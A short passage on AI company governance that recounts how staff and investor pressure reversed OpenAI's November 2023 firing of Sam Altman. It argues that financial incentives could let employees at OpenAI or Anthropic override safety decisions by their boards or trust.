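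In November 2023, pressure from OpenAI's staff and investors helped reverse a board decision they had no formal power to overrule. The board had fired Altman, as it had the legal right to do, saying he had not been "consistently candid". More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, many of them expecting to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety, but employees could respond the same way to a safety decision that made their shares worth much less. At Anthropic, employees might not need to threaten to leave, because if Mowshowitz is right, they could vote with the founders to overrule the trust.
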